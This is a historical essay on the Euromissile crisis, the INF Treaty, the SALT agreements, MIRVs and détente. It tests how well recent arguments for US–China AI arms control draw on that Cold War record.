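The first cruise missiles reached Britain on 14 November 1983. West Germany's parliament approved deployment on 22 November, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day. Moscow then moved more missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. That autumn, some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise might be cover for an attack. At the end of 1983, four years after NATO made the dual-track decision, anyone judging it as arms control would have called it a failure.

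### From the walkout to the treaty

Moscow had insisted that it would not return to the talks until NATO removed the new missiles. It dropped that demand in January 1985, with the missiles still in place, when Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to open negotiations covering long-range, medium-range and space weapons. Konstantin Chernenko was still the Soviet leader, so a change of leader does not explain the reversal. This helps Ford's case, but the Soviets had another reason to come back. In 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to shoot down missiles, partly from space, and Moscow badly wanted to stop it.

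Gorbachev took power on 11 March 1985, the day before the new talks opened. He suspended SS-20 deployments in Europe in April and Soviet nuclear tests in August. The United States continued its own deployments and tests.

Gorbachev met Reagan in Geneva in November 1985. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, he came away understanding that Reagan answered to American voters as well as to arms manufacturers and sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Two months later, Gorbachev proposed abolishing them in three stages. The first would halve the long-range arsenals and remove all medium-range missiles from Europe.

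The Soviet General Staff had written the plan before the Geneva summit. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and his colleagues thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse it, and that if they accepted, the Soviet Union could make full use of its advantage in conventional forces. Reagan's zero option of 1981 also came from officials who thought a Soviet refusal would be useful. Both Gorbachev and Reagan turned out to be sincere about the proposals.

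Reagan took Gorbachev's proposal seriously and wrote in his diary that turning it down would be hard to explain. Almost every allied government except Helmut Kohl's in Bonn opposed it, as did much of Reagan's own administration. Reagan's reply in February 1986 addressed only the medium-range missiles, and Gorbachev wrongly concluded that Washington had dismissed the rest as propaganda.

At Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviets nearly accepted the zero option for Europe. They stopped demanding that British and French missiles count on the Western side and agreed to deep cuts in their own missiles in Asia. But they offered this only as part of a package that also covered long-range weapons and limited SDI. Reagan would not accept the limits on SDI, and the summit ended without a deal.

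Gorbachev untied the package four months later. On 25 February 1987, his ally Alexander Yakovlev sent him a memorandum arguing for the change. The National Security Archive (2019), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, calls it the most powerful single argument for the decision. Yakovlev wrote mainly about American politics. He argued that the right was running the administration, that the Iran–Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, and that Gorbachev needed a striking initiative soon to get any agreement before Reagan left office. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, which would look bad in Europe. The Politburo agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February.

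In Moscow in April, Shultz asked for the treaty to cover shorter-range missiles too, including the Oka, a new weapon that the Soviets said could fly only 400 kilometres. He warned that the United States would otherwise deploy similar missiles, although it had none at the time. Gorbachev gave up the Oka. He arranged for Akhromeyev, who opposed the concession, to join the meeting only after that discussion had ended. American suspicion about the stated range had some basis, because Soviet working papers from that October put the missile's real range at up to 600 kilometres with a modification.

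Marshal Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, called the concession a "state crime". Then in May, Mathias Rust, a West German amateur pilot, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the humiliation to replace Sokolov with a more loyal minister.

Washington and its allies also had to accept their own proposal, and some had second thoughts. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger were among those who reconsidered their support once it was clear that Gorbachev would agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can Reagan Show Trump How to Save the INF Treaty?*. Margaret Thatcher was doubtful about including the shorter-range missiles. Weinberger wanted to keep some missiles with non-nuclear warheads, but Reagan overruled him. Kohl removed the last big obstacle in August by promising to scrap West Germany's own older Pershings.

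Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December, and the Senate later approved it by 93 votes to 5, according to the National Institute for Public Policy. The Soviet Union destroyed 889 medium-range and 957 shorter-range missiles, and the United States destroyed 677 medium-range and 169 shorter-range ones. More than two-thirds of the 2,692 missiles destroyed were Soviet. Inspectors from each country watched the other's missiles being destroyed, which no earlier US–Soviet arms treaty had required.

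### Four explanations and the calendar

Historians and former officials have offered at least four causes for the Soviet change of position: NATO's missiles, Gorbachev's ideas, a failing economy and public protest. All four were present at some point, so comparing when each should have produced a concession helps to weigh them.

If deploying the missiles produced the treaty, Moscow should have made concessions as deployment approached or soon after it began. In December 1982, before deployment, Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, made a small concession by offering to cut the SS-20s in Europe to 162, matching the British and French missiles, if NATO cancelled its deployment. After deployment began, the Soviet position hardened for more than a year. Moscow accepted zero intermediate-range missiles in Europe only at Reykjavik, almost three years after the first NATO missiles arrived. Anatoly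 Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington for most of this period, wrote in his memoirs that "Reagan's belligerence backfired".

The missiles explain much better why Gorbachev wanted this particular treaty. In a meeting to prepare for a summit, he described the Pershing IIs as "a gun pressed to our temple". NATO experts calculated that a Pershing II would take 15 to 20 minutes to reach its target, while the Soviets said five to eight. Gassert and colleagues attribute the difference to Soviet warning systems, which could confirm a launch only after about ten minutes. American specialists thought Moscow exaggerated the danger of a surprise strike on its leaders. Gorbachev never believed them, and his fear matters here even if they were right.

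That fear also makes the treaty look less unequal. McGuire says that it heavily favoured the United States, and Gorbachev did give up more than twice as many missiles. But he also removed a danger to Soviet territory that had no American equivalent, because the Pershing IIs could hit the Soviet Union within minutes, while the SS-20s had never threatened the American mainland. If NATO had never deployed, Washington would have had no missiles of that kind to give up in return.

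Luke Griffith's history of American policy, *Unraveling the Gray Area Problem* (2023), traces the treaty to the 1979 decision, which it credits the Carter administration with devising. That seems fair to Carter, whose role admirers of Reagan's toughness tend to forget, but it doesn't explain why the treaty wasn't signed until 1987.

Gorbachev's arrival is the explanation that fits the dates best. Three leaders before him refused the zero option, and he accepted it in under two years. He made nearly all the large Soviet concessions, on British and French missiles, SDI, the Oka and inspections. James Graham Wilson's *The Triumph of Improvisation* (2014) argues that he and Reagan adapted to events and to each other more than they followed a plan, and the sequence from Reykjavik to February 1987 seems largely to fit that account. Gorbachev linked the issues in a single package, failed to get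 agreement, and separated INF from the rest when someone pointed out that Reagan's time in office was running out.

Gorbachev's "new thinking" had precedents in Soviet military research. Studies by a General Staff institute in 1968 and 1972 had found that a nuclear war would wreck the Soviet army's own offensive. Soviet plans called for advances of 150 kilometres a day, but the studies concluded that the troops would not manage 50 and that most would die of radiation. Soviet planners knew this for well over a decade while their government deployed SS-20s, so the knowledge didn't lead to a treaty until a leader was willing to act on it.

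Scientists may have mattered too. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista emphasises contacts between Soviet and Western scientists. Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, two of Gorbachev's scientific advisers, doubted that SDI would work. Savranskaya and Blanton think they helped to calm Gorbachev about it by early 1987.

As long as Gorbachev feared SDI, the American missile defence programme, he refused to agree a deal on medium-range missiles unless Reagan limited it. He dropped that condition as his fear faded. SDI may have helped to bring Moscow back to the talks in 1985, but by 1986 it was holding up the treaty. This is a serious problem for McGuire's account, which lists American missile defence among the pressures that made Gorbachev sign.

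The Soviet economy was under strain. Oil, a major export, lost much of its value in 1986, and that January Anatoly Chernyaev, who became one of Gorbachev's main advisers, wrote in his diary that the country could not recover until it shed the burden of the arms race. If this strain drove Soviet policy, Moscow should have been interested in almost any agreement that saved money, and most interested in those that saved the most. Gorbachev did care more about halving long-range weapons. But the INF Treaty saved little by comparison, and the Oka missiles were expensive to destroy. He announced large cuts to the military budget only in January 1989, more than a year after he signed the treaty. The economy helps explain why he wanted better relations with Washington, but it explains much less about why he reached a deal on these missiles in 1987.

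Yakovlev's memorandum supports the same conclusion, since he based his argument on neither the economy nor the danger of the Pershings. But it is limited evidence, because he was writing to a man who already wanted an agreement and needed only to persuade him about timing. The Soviet General Staff's files are the most likely to show how much the Pershings worried Soviet planners, but those archives remain closed, as Savranskaya and Blanton acknowledge.

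The Nation called the INF Treaty a "result of" the mass campaigns for disarmament in Europe and the United States, which peaked between 1981 and 1983. If those campaigns had succeeded, NATO would not have deployed its missiles, and the Soviet Union might have kept its SS-20s. Gassert concludes in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* that the West German movement failed to stop the deployment but turned the public further toward peace.

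Protest probably delayed Soviet concessions at first. Schmidt thought Moscow overestimated the movement, and a government that expects demonstrators to stop a deployment has little reason to make concessions to stop it. But protest had more influence on the terms of the treaty than on its date. West German and Dutch ministers had raised the zero option partly to answer their critics, and Reagan adopted it with European opinion in mind. In February 1987, Yakovlev and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, both argued that a bold offer would repair the Soviet Union's standing with the European public.

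Susan Colbourn's *Euromissiles* (2022) concentrates on NATO. According to New Books Network's summary, *Susan Colbourn, "Euromissiles"*, she argues that the crisis within the alliance mattered as much to the end of the Cold War as any meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev. Her emphasis is useful because Washington could not simply order deployment. Five European governments had to accept the missiles, in the face of some of the largest protests of the Cold War.

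NATO's missiles were probably necessary for a treaty that abolished the SS-20s, because they gave Washington something to trade and Moscow a reason to trade. They were not enough on their own. When they were deployed in November 1983, under Andropov, the Soviets walked out of the talks and conceded nothing. The clearest comparison is the Oka episode of April 1987, when an American threat to deploy missiles that did not yet exist won a major concession in a single visit. The main difference was the Soviet leader and what he wanted from the United States.

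### What the comparisons with AI leave out

Ford doesn't write about AI, but strategists who want to bargain from a lead rely on much the same reasoning, and he is right that Moscow would have had little to gain from abolishing its SS-20s if NATO had stayed at zero. But he says the zero option could be introduced only after NATO had answered the SS-20s with missiles of its own. Reagan offered it two years before the first of those missiles arrived. Ford also leaves out the years of deadlock after that offer, and so doesn't address why pressure failed for so long.

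Ford himself describes a later US attempt to repeat the episode. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review cited the deployments of the 1980s as a reason to think that a new sea-launched nuclear missile might bring Russia to negotiate. Russia, which Washington was accusing of breaking the INF Treaty, did not respond, and the treaty ended the following year. This was a weak test because the missile was still only planned, but it is a reason for caution about using the 1987 treaty as a model for strategy.

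McGuire is right that the Soviet Union accepted lopsided cuts and that Gorbachev wanted relief from the arms race. His claim that Gorbachev signed because he had concluded he could not win is doubtful. Gorbachev also saw the treaty as a first step toward much larger cuts and a partnership with Washington. The drafters of his abolition plan even thought the plan might leave the Soviet Union stronger in Europe. If Gorbachev had changed his mind about what the competition was for, and not only about his chances in it, a larger American lead would not necessarily have the same effect on Xi.

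Timing is also a problem for anyone who wants to build a lead first. NATO deployed its first missiles four years after its dual-track decision, and the treaty took another four. Leopold Aschenbrenner hopes for a two-year lead in AI, which is half the time NATO needed to begin deployment. Gorbachev, who signed the treaty, was the fourth Soviet leader to deal with the decision, whereas Xi has led China since 2012 and has no obvious successor.

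Sanders is right that rivals with thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other negotiated a real agreement. It also went further than most experts had thought possible, because both leaders wanted more than their officials did. But he begins the story with the two leaders negotiating and leaves out the missiles each had to trade. He also doesn't say what Trump should offer Xi or what would make Xi accept.

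Reagan is also an odd model for a pause. In the early 1980s, American peace campaigners demanded a "nuclear freeze", a halt by both countries to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Reagan opposed it, arguing that it would preserve the Soviet advantage and remove Moscow's reason to negotiate. Gorbachev did pause nuclear testing, for about eighteen months, but the United States didn't join him. He ended the halt two days before he separated the INF talks from the rest of the package. Pausing may have helped convince the Western public that he was sincere.

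Wheeler and Holmes have better evidence for their claim than Sanders has for his. The National Security Archive (2017), describing the book *The Last Superpower Summits*, says the meetings from 1985 onward dramatically reduced both sides' sense of threat. Jack Matlock, then the US ambassador in Moscow, thought the Soviet offer of inspections "anytime, anywhere" became a symbol of new trust. It is hard to imagine Andropov making that offer, which went further than the Americans were ready to accept.

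Yet trust grew slowly. Gorbachev decided to untie the package fifteen months after the Geneva summit, and another summit failed in between. In April 1987, two days after giving up the Oka, he told the Politburo that his talk with Shultz had been "good but empty". At the same meeting he said that the treaty was still in the Soviet Union's interest and that he would keep pressing for it.

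## What did the SALT agreements restrain?

Henry Kissinger negotiated the first SALT agreements for Richard Nixon. A few weeks before he died in 2023, he drew on that experience to write about AI with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official. Kissinger and Allison (2023) argue in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that the lessons of the nuclear era "offer the best guidance available" to leaders facing AI. They give SALT half a sentence, saying that the talks "limited increases in missile launchers". They wanted Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss AI privately at a summit and then set up an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists. In the longer run, they hoped for an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

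Mike Lyons, a West Point graduate and combat veteran, relies on SALT more heavily in RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026), which calls for "SALT for the algorithm age". He argues that SALT "didn't require trust", only a shared view that having no agreement was worse than having an imperfect one. He wants Xi's promise of human control over nuclear weapons put in writing, in a form Washington can verify, and a cabinet-level meeting on military AI by the end of 2026, leading to shared testing standards and limits on the use of AI in battle.

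ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, published the week after the Geneva talks of May 2024, says few commentators who make the nuclear comparison have "really read all that much history". It supports more talks, mainly because they could make each country's work more visible to the other. But it calls it "absurd" to think either country would voluntarily restrain its own AI development before progress levels off.

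### The terms of 1972

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each. Both feared that a country with a good defence would be tempted to strike first, since it could shoot down whatever missiles the other side had left. A defence also gave the other side a reason to build more missiles to get through it.

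The ABM Treaty greatly reduced American plans for missile defence. Nixon's Safeguard programme called for 12 sites, but the United States finished only one, in North Dakota, and shut most of it down within months. The Soviet Union kept the system it had built around Moscow. The treaty had no expiry date and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The Interim Agreement, the other half of SALT I, was weaker and due to last only five years. Both countries promised not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. They could add launchers on submarines, up to a ceiling, if they scrapped an equal number of older launchers.

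| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed, after scrapping older ones | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The submarine figures come from the agreement's protocol, reproduced in *SALT I* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research organisation in Washington. The agreement gives no figures for land-based launchers, only the date after which neither side could start building new ones. For those, the table uses the standard figures from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, though some historians give slightly different ones.

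By this count, the Soviet Union had 2,358 launchers in 1972 and the United States had 1,710. American critics noticed the gap, but the agreement didn't count bombers, of which the United States had far more, or warheads. The United States had chosen to stop adding missile launchers in the 1960s, while the Soviet Union was deploying 200 to 300 new missiles a year. The freeze therefore interrupted a Soviet building programme without stopping anything the United States had planned to build.

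Neither country had to admit inspectors. Each monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines, but not the number of warheads inside a missile's nose.

### Why MIRVs escaped

A MIRV is a set of warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target. In the first half of the 1970s, the United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with 550 Minuteman III missiles, which carried three warheads each. The number of launchers stayed at 550, but the number of warheads rose from 550 to 1,650. Article IV of the Interim Agreement allowed this because it let either country modernise or replace the missiles in its existing launchers.

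Lyndon Johnson approved the American MIRV programme in 1965, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The first test flight took place on 16 August 1968, weeks before talks on limiting missiles could have begun. Days later, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks didn't open until November 1969, under Nixon. Raymond Garthoff, who later served on the American delegation, believed Johnson would have been ready to propose a complete ban on both MIRVs and missile defences.

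The delay mattered because a ban on MIRVs was much easier to verify before testing was complete. Satellites and radar could detect test flights, but once a country had tested its MIRVs enough to rely on them, only an inspector looking inside the missile could tell whether it carried one warhead or three. Kieninger (2016) reports in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history based on American records, that by June 1969 the United States had made seven test flights and scheduled 21 more for the following year.

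Gerard Smith, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the SALT delegation, wanted to use that year. He proposed that both countries "stop where we are", with no new launchers, no MIRVs and no missile defences. He warned that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon refused to let him put the proposal to the Soviets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed even a pause in testing, because they thought it would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary.

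Pentagon officials told Congress that the Soviets might already be close to having their own MIRVs. According to Krepon's *Why MIRV?*, the officials cited Soviet tests of a missile that dropped three warheads without aiming them separately. In 1972, when asked about the difference between such a missile and one with MIRVs, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird said he had never "gotten into the semantics".

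Congress was still pressing for a ban on MIRVs, so in April 1970 the administration offered one that would have prohibited testing and deployment but not production, and would have required inspections on Soviet soil. The United States had nearly finished its tests, so it could have gone on stockpiling warheads while the Soviet Union, which had not begun testing, could not have developed any. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment, with no inspections and no limit on testing, which would have let it catch up.

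Kieninger argues that Kissinger designed the American offer to fail, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, said the same in his memoirs. Kissinger gave a different explanation in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, published in Time in 1983. He said the administration kept MIRVs because they were the only new long-range offensive programme with funding in the middle of the Vietnam War. He also said officials had doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American silos, and that Moscow had "ignored our hints" about a ban.

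Kissinger's point about funding is fair, given the speed of the Soviet buildup and the mood in Congress. His remark about hints is hard to accept, because Nixon had forbidden the American delegation to raise MIRVs in the first round of talks. Still, the Soviet delegation didn't raise them either. Moscow had rejected Johnson's proposal for a missile freeze in 1964, when the Soviet Union was behind, and a ban on MIRV testing would have left it behind in that technology too. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have accepted Smith's plan, as Kieninger acknowledges.

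*Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter, 1977) disputed the common belief that a MIRV ban had been possible only before 1970. Potter was at least partly right, because in 1993 George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed a treaty banning MIRVs on land-based missiles. But the treaty came two decades later, after thousands more warheads had been deployed, and it never entered into force.

### What the lead was worth

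In the spring of 1973, Kissinger asked Leonid Brezhnev to freeze tests of MIRVs on Soviet land-based missiles, while the United States kept the MIRVs it had already deployed. Brezhnev refused. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs that summer, about five years after the United States. In August, Kissinger told the new defence secretary, James Schlesinger, that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

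By early 1974 American officials had little left to trade. Kissinger considered giving up the B-1 bomber or the Trident submarine in return for limits on Soviet MIRVs. Neither weapon was yet in service, but both had strong support in the Pentagon. In 1969 he could have offered to stop the American MIRV programme, an offer worth much more to the Soviets before they had a programme of their own.

The Pentagon counted about 4,000 US strategic warheads in 1970 and about 9,200 at the start of 1979, including the weapons on bombers, although the number of US missile launchers stayed at 1,710. Its count of Soviet warheads rose from about 1,800 to about 5,000 over the same period. A limit on launchers therefore allowed both countries to more than double the number of warheads they could deliver.

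MIRVs also made a first strike look more attractive on paper. An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each must use at least one missile for every silo it destroys, so it gains nothing in the exchange. If each missile carries ten warheads and the attacker aims two at each silo, a single missile can destroy five silos. By the 1980s the Soviet Union had 308 large SS-18 missiles carrying more than 3,000 warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* reports that Western strategists thought this force could destroy 65 to 80 per cent of American silos and have more than 1,000 warheads left.

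Those strategists were too alarmed. Pavel Podvig found from Soviet records that American intelligence had overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles (*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, 2008). The fear still affected American politics for years, and many people blamed SALT for it.

In December 1974, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. This was not quite candid. Michael Krepon, an arms-control historian and former official, notes in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) that Kissinger sent Nixon a memorandum in July 1970 describing how Soviet MIRVs would endanger American silos. Smith's agency had predicted much the same a year earlier. Kissinger seems to have understood the danger and judged it distant enough to accept.

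This episode is awkward for the argument that the United States should build a lead in AI before it negotiates. The United States had a clear lead in a new weapon and was already in talks with its rival, but it chose to keep the lead rather than reach an agreement. When it changed its mind four years later, the Soviet Union was catching up and no longer needed to make concessions in return for American restraint.

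### The price of approval

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, and only two senators voted against the Interim Agreement. According to Arms Control Wonk's *SALT's Rise and Fall* (2012), these margins concealed deep reservations. Laird and the Joint Chiefs had objected to much of the negotiation and expected something in return for their support.

SALT I helped the Nixon administration secure funding for new weapons. Soon after the Moscow summit, the administration asked Congress for money for the next generation of strategic forces. The programmes that went forward included the Trident submarine and its missile, the B-1 bomber, and studies for a large new land-based missile, the MX. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) explains that Nixon needed these programmes to win over the Pentagon and his own conservative supporters.

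The administration also had trouble explaining why the Soviet Union should have more launchers. Officials could say that Moscow had been building missiles and Washington hadn't, but Marshall Wright, who handled relations with Congress, thought this would convince only about 5 per cent of Americans. He expected the rest to ask, "if we needed a program, why the hell didn't we have one".

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state, made that question a condition. In his amendment to the 1972 resolution approving the Interim Agreement, he asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union, but he didn't ask for those levels to be low. When Gerald Ford and Brezhnev met in Vladivostok in November 1974, they agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320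 could carry MIRVs. The equal ceilings largely met Jackson's demand, but neither country had to give up much, and both could deploy many more warheads. Jackson still criticised the deal, partly because Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more.

### SALT II, unratified and observed

SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, fixed some of the faults of SALT I. It counted bombers as well as missiles, and lowered the overall ceiling on them from 2,400 to 2,250 by the end of 1981. It allowed no more than 820 land-based missiles with MIRVs. It also limited how many warheads each type of missile could carry, with a maximum of ten for land-based missiles. That limit affected the SS-18, which was big enough to carry more.

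Conservatives in Washington were sceptical of SALT II well before it was signed. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) pointed out that Carter's officials were reusing many of the arguments Nixon's officials had used to sell SALT I. Kissinger gave SALT II only lukewarm support. He told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs, nine years after he had helped keep an agreement from covering them. The Senate never voted on SALT II.

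Both governments observed most of SALT II's limits. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" during his 1980 campaign, but as president he said in 1982 that he would do nothing to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he had an older submarine dismantled so that a new Trident submarine would not put the United States over a limit on missiles with MIRVs. He abandoned the limits in 1986, citing Soviet violations, and that November the United States exceeded one by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

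Kissinger and Allison could have used this episode, because it is one of the clearest examples of limits affecting what a government did. Reagan disliked the treaty and was not legally bound by it as he would have been by a ratified one, but he still gave up a working submarine. His officials also had a practical reason for restraint, since the Soviet Union had open missile production lines and could probably have expanded its forces faster. The restraint was incomplete, however. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers when it signed, and it didn't make the cuts to 2,250 because the treaty never took effect.

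### Advantage or stability?

Maurer (2022) argues in *Competitive arms control* that Nixon, Kissinger and Laird used SALT to steer the nuclear competition toward areas where the United States was strong. On this view, they left MIRVs out deliberately. The agreement stopped the Soviets from adding launchers, which they built quickly, but left both sides free to improve their technology, where the Americans expected to win. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the competition in technology gave the United States a significant advantage.

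Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) extends the argument to the later Cold War. Green argues that American leaders kept seeking an advantage even after each side could destroy the other, because they doubted that the balance was as secure as many strategists believed. Those strategists had expected rivals to stop seeking an advantage at that point. Cameron, describing work by Green and Austin Long, adds that some officials hoped new weapons could limit the damage from a nuclear war, and that others cared more about how the balance looked to allies and Moscow.

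Cameron accepts much of this evidence but argues that arms control had a larger purpose, which was to prevent war by managing problems that worried both superpowers, such as the future of Germany and the spread of nuclear weapons. SALT also helped Nixon respond to the American public's growing hostility to the cost of the Cold War. Cameron thinks new American weapons reassured allies who might otherwise have built their own. He would therefore accept some of the race in technology as necessary for a stable order.

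Other defenders emphasise what SALT began. The Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements Were Concluded* (2022) credits the 1972 agreements with starting to slow the arms race. That is true of launchers and missile defences, but not of warheads. Krepon is more careful in Arms Control Wonk's *SALT I, Fifty Years On*. He admits the Interim Agreement was full of loopholes but thinks the negotiators produced the definitions and monitoring arrangements that later treaties needed. He also thinks the ABM Treaty made deep cuts possible, because neither side had to keep extra missiles to overcome a defence.

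Thomas Schelling, one of the theorists who developed arms control, approved of the 1972 agreements at first. By 1985 he was complaining that the negotiators had argued about numbers and ignored the technical features that threatened stability, such as accuracy and the number of warheads per target. Pulcini, in *The 1972 Moscow Summit*, puts some of the blame on how the administration promoted the agreements, letting Americans believe that SALT would end the competition when it was only meant to regulate it.

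Maurer describes American motives in 1972 better than the defenders do. In July 1971 Nixon blocked Smith from proposing a complete ban on missile defences while the Soviet delegation was asking about one, and in May 1972 he told Kissinger that he "couldn't care less" about SALT. An administration that mainly wanted stability would have seriously explored a ban on MIRVs. But Congress also limited Nixon's choices, so a pure strategy of advantage doesn't fully explain his policy. The Senate had saved his Safeguard missile-defence programme by a single vote in 1969, and he doubted that Congress would pay for many new missiles. He used Safeguard as a bargaining chip partly because he might have lost it anyway.

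What the agreements did after 1972 is a separate question from the motives behind them. Reagan's decision to scrap a submarine in 1985 fits Cameron and Krepon's accounts better than Maurer's, because it shows a competitive president accepting a limit for the sake of predictability. The hoped-for advantage also didn't turn out as planned. The United States kept its lead in total warheads through the 1970s, as Kissinger had promised the Senate, but Soviet MIRVs arrived sooner than he expected and went onto larger missiles. Kieninger calls the policy self-defeating for this reason.

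### How the AI essays use SALT

Kissinger and Allison's half-sentence is accurate, since SALT did limit increases in launchers. But they don't mention MIRVs, although Kissinger had written in Time that MIRVs had "doomed the SALT approach". They also don't say that the Senate never approved the 1979 treaty.

Kissinger and Allison think that governments must agree on restraints before they build AI into their security, because AI is advancing too fast for long negotiations. Omitting MIRVs weakens their argument, because MIRVs are the best example they could have given. The United States began flight-testing them in August 1968 and finished the main series of tests in the summer of 1970, so Washington and Moscow had two years to agree on a ban that relied on watching tests. They let 15 months of that time pass without starting formal talks.

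They also claim that no great power has ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. The ABM Treaty, which they praise in the same essay, comes close to an exception. Both countries had begun to build missile defences and agreed not to defend their whole territory. They kept doing research, though, and many American experts doubted that the defences would work. The treaty may show only that rivals can give up a technology when they don't expect much from it.

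The history of SALT gives mixed support to Kissinger and Allison's recommendation of a summit. At a 1967 summit in New Jersey, Johnson pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, for missile talks without success, because the Politburo hadn't authorised Kosygin to bargain. Kissinger and Dobrynin later reached the main SALT compromise in private talks. Biden and Xi did meet a month after the essay appeared, and their meeting led to the Geneva talks.

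Allison's *The National Insecurity of AI* (2024) is less accurate than his earlier essay with Kissinger. He writes that each superpower built an arsenal of more than 50,000 warheads and that they then negotiated treaties limiting the warheads each deployed. Neither country ever had 50,000 at once, and the earlier essay gave a figure of more than 60,000 for the two combined. The treaties that capped total deployed warheads came in 1991 and later, after most of the growth in warheads from MIRVs had already happened.

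Lyons is right that SALT didn't depend on trust. Each government could check the main limits by satellite, and the preamble to the Interim Agreement mentions trust only as something the agreement might strengthen. But he asks for AI commitments to be verified with the rigour "we once used for warhead counts", and SALT I didn't count warheads. Its negotiators limited launchers instead because satellites could see them. Satellites can't show whether a country is keeping its promise to leave humans in charge of nuclear decisions, and Lyons doesn't say what inspectors would check instead.

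Lyons also assumes that both governments signed because they feared unlimited competition more than an imperfect deal. Some officials did, but Nixon also faced an election and a Congress reluctant to pay for missiles, and Soviet leaders wanted the prestige of being treated as America's equal. Lyons would need to find similar motives in Washington and Beijing today. He also doesn't discuss how the SALT agreements turned out, which readers would want to know before supporting a similar deal.

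ChinaTalk gives the best account of the three. It explains that limits on the number of weapons made their quality more important, which is the main lesson of the MIRV episode. But it doesn't mention MIRVs, and it discusses this change mostly as a development of the 1980s. It also makes at least one mistake. It says that Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, decided not to begin research on a missile shield, but in 1967 they announced that they would deploy one.

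Its claim that voluntary restraint is "absurd" fits MIRVs but is too strong for missile defence. In 1972 American defences were more advanced than Soviet ones, yet both countries built much less than they might have. This also counts against Chris McGuire's claim that a trailing country accepts limits only once it thinks it has lost. The Soviet Union accepted limits on missile defence while it trailed, and it did not intend to give up the wider competition.

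ChinaTalk points out that Moscow turned down a freeze in 1964, when it was far behind in missiles, and began serious talks only when it had nearly caught up. Strategists who favour a large American lead tend to miss this. Soviet leaders wouldn't sign an agreement that fixed their country in second place, and Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib expect China to refuse too.

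## What was détente, and where did China stand in it?

SALT was one part of détente. Nixon and Kissinger also wanted Soviet help in leaving Vietnam, calmer relations in Europe and some rules for competing elsewhere. In return, they offered Moscow trade and recognition as an equal. Writers on US–China relations began using the word "détente" again in 2026, but most meant something more limited.

McFaul, in *Détente 2.0*, hoped that Trump's May summit with Xi in Beijing would be boring. Rush Doshi, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan*, thought Xi wanted to lock in a favourable truce that would outlast Trump, with a "post-trade war détente" as the baseline. Medeiros, in *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties*, warned that Washington was going further to accommodate Beijing than Nixon's détente had, and cited the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips. All three were describing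 a lull after a trade war, but Jon Czin, a former CIA analyst, thought even that description was too generous. In ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* (2026), he called the situation a stalemate in which each government had learned that the other could hurt it.

### Ferguson's détente and Carnegie's objection

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for "a new détente based on AI arms control". He begins with Kissinger's 1957 book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* and says the world desperately needs someone of Kissinger's breadth to write its equivalent for AI. Kissinger's book is an odd model for détente, because it argued that the United States could fight a limited nuclear war.

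Ferguson leaves the doctrine for someone else to write, but he proposes some terms. He wants America's AI companies to sign a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and he wants the United States to restrain itself. He also wants Washington and Beijing to use their "duopoly" on advanced AI to stop the spread of models as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic system that finds security flaws in software so well that the company restricted its release. He doesn't explain how either government would check the other.

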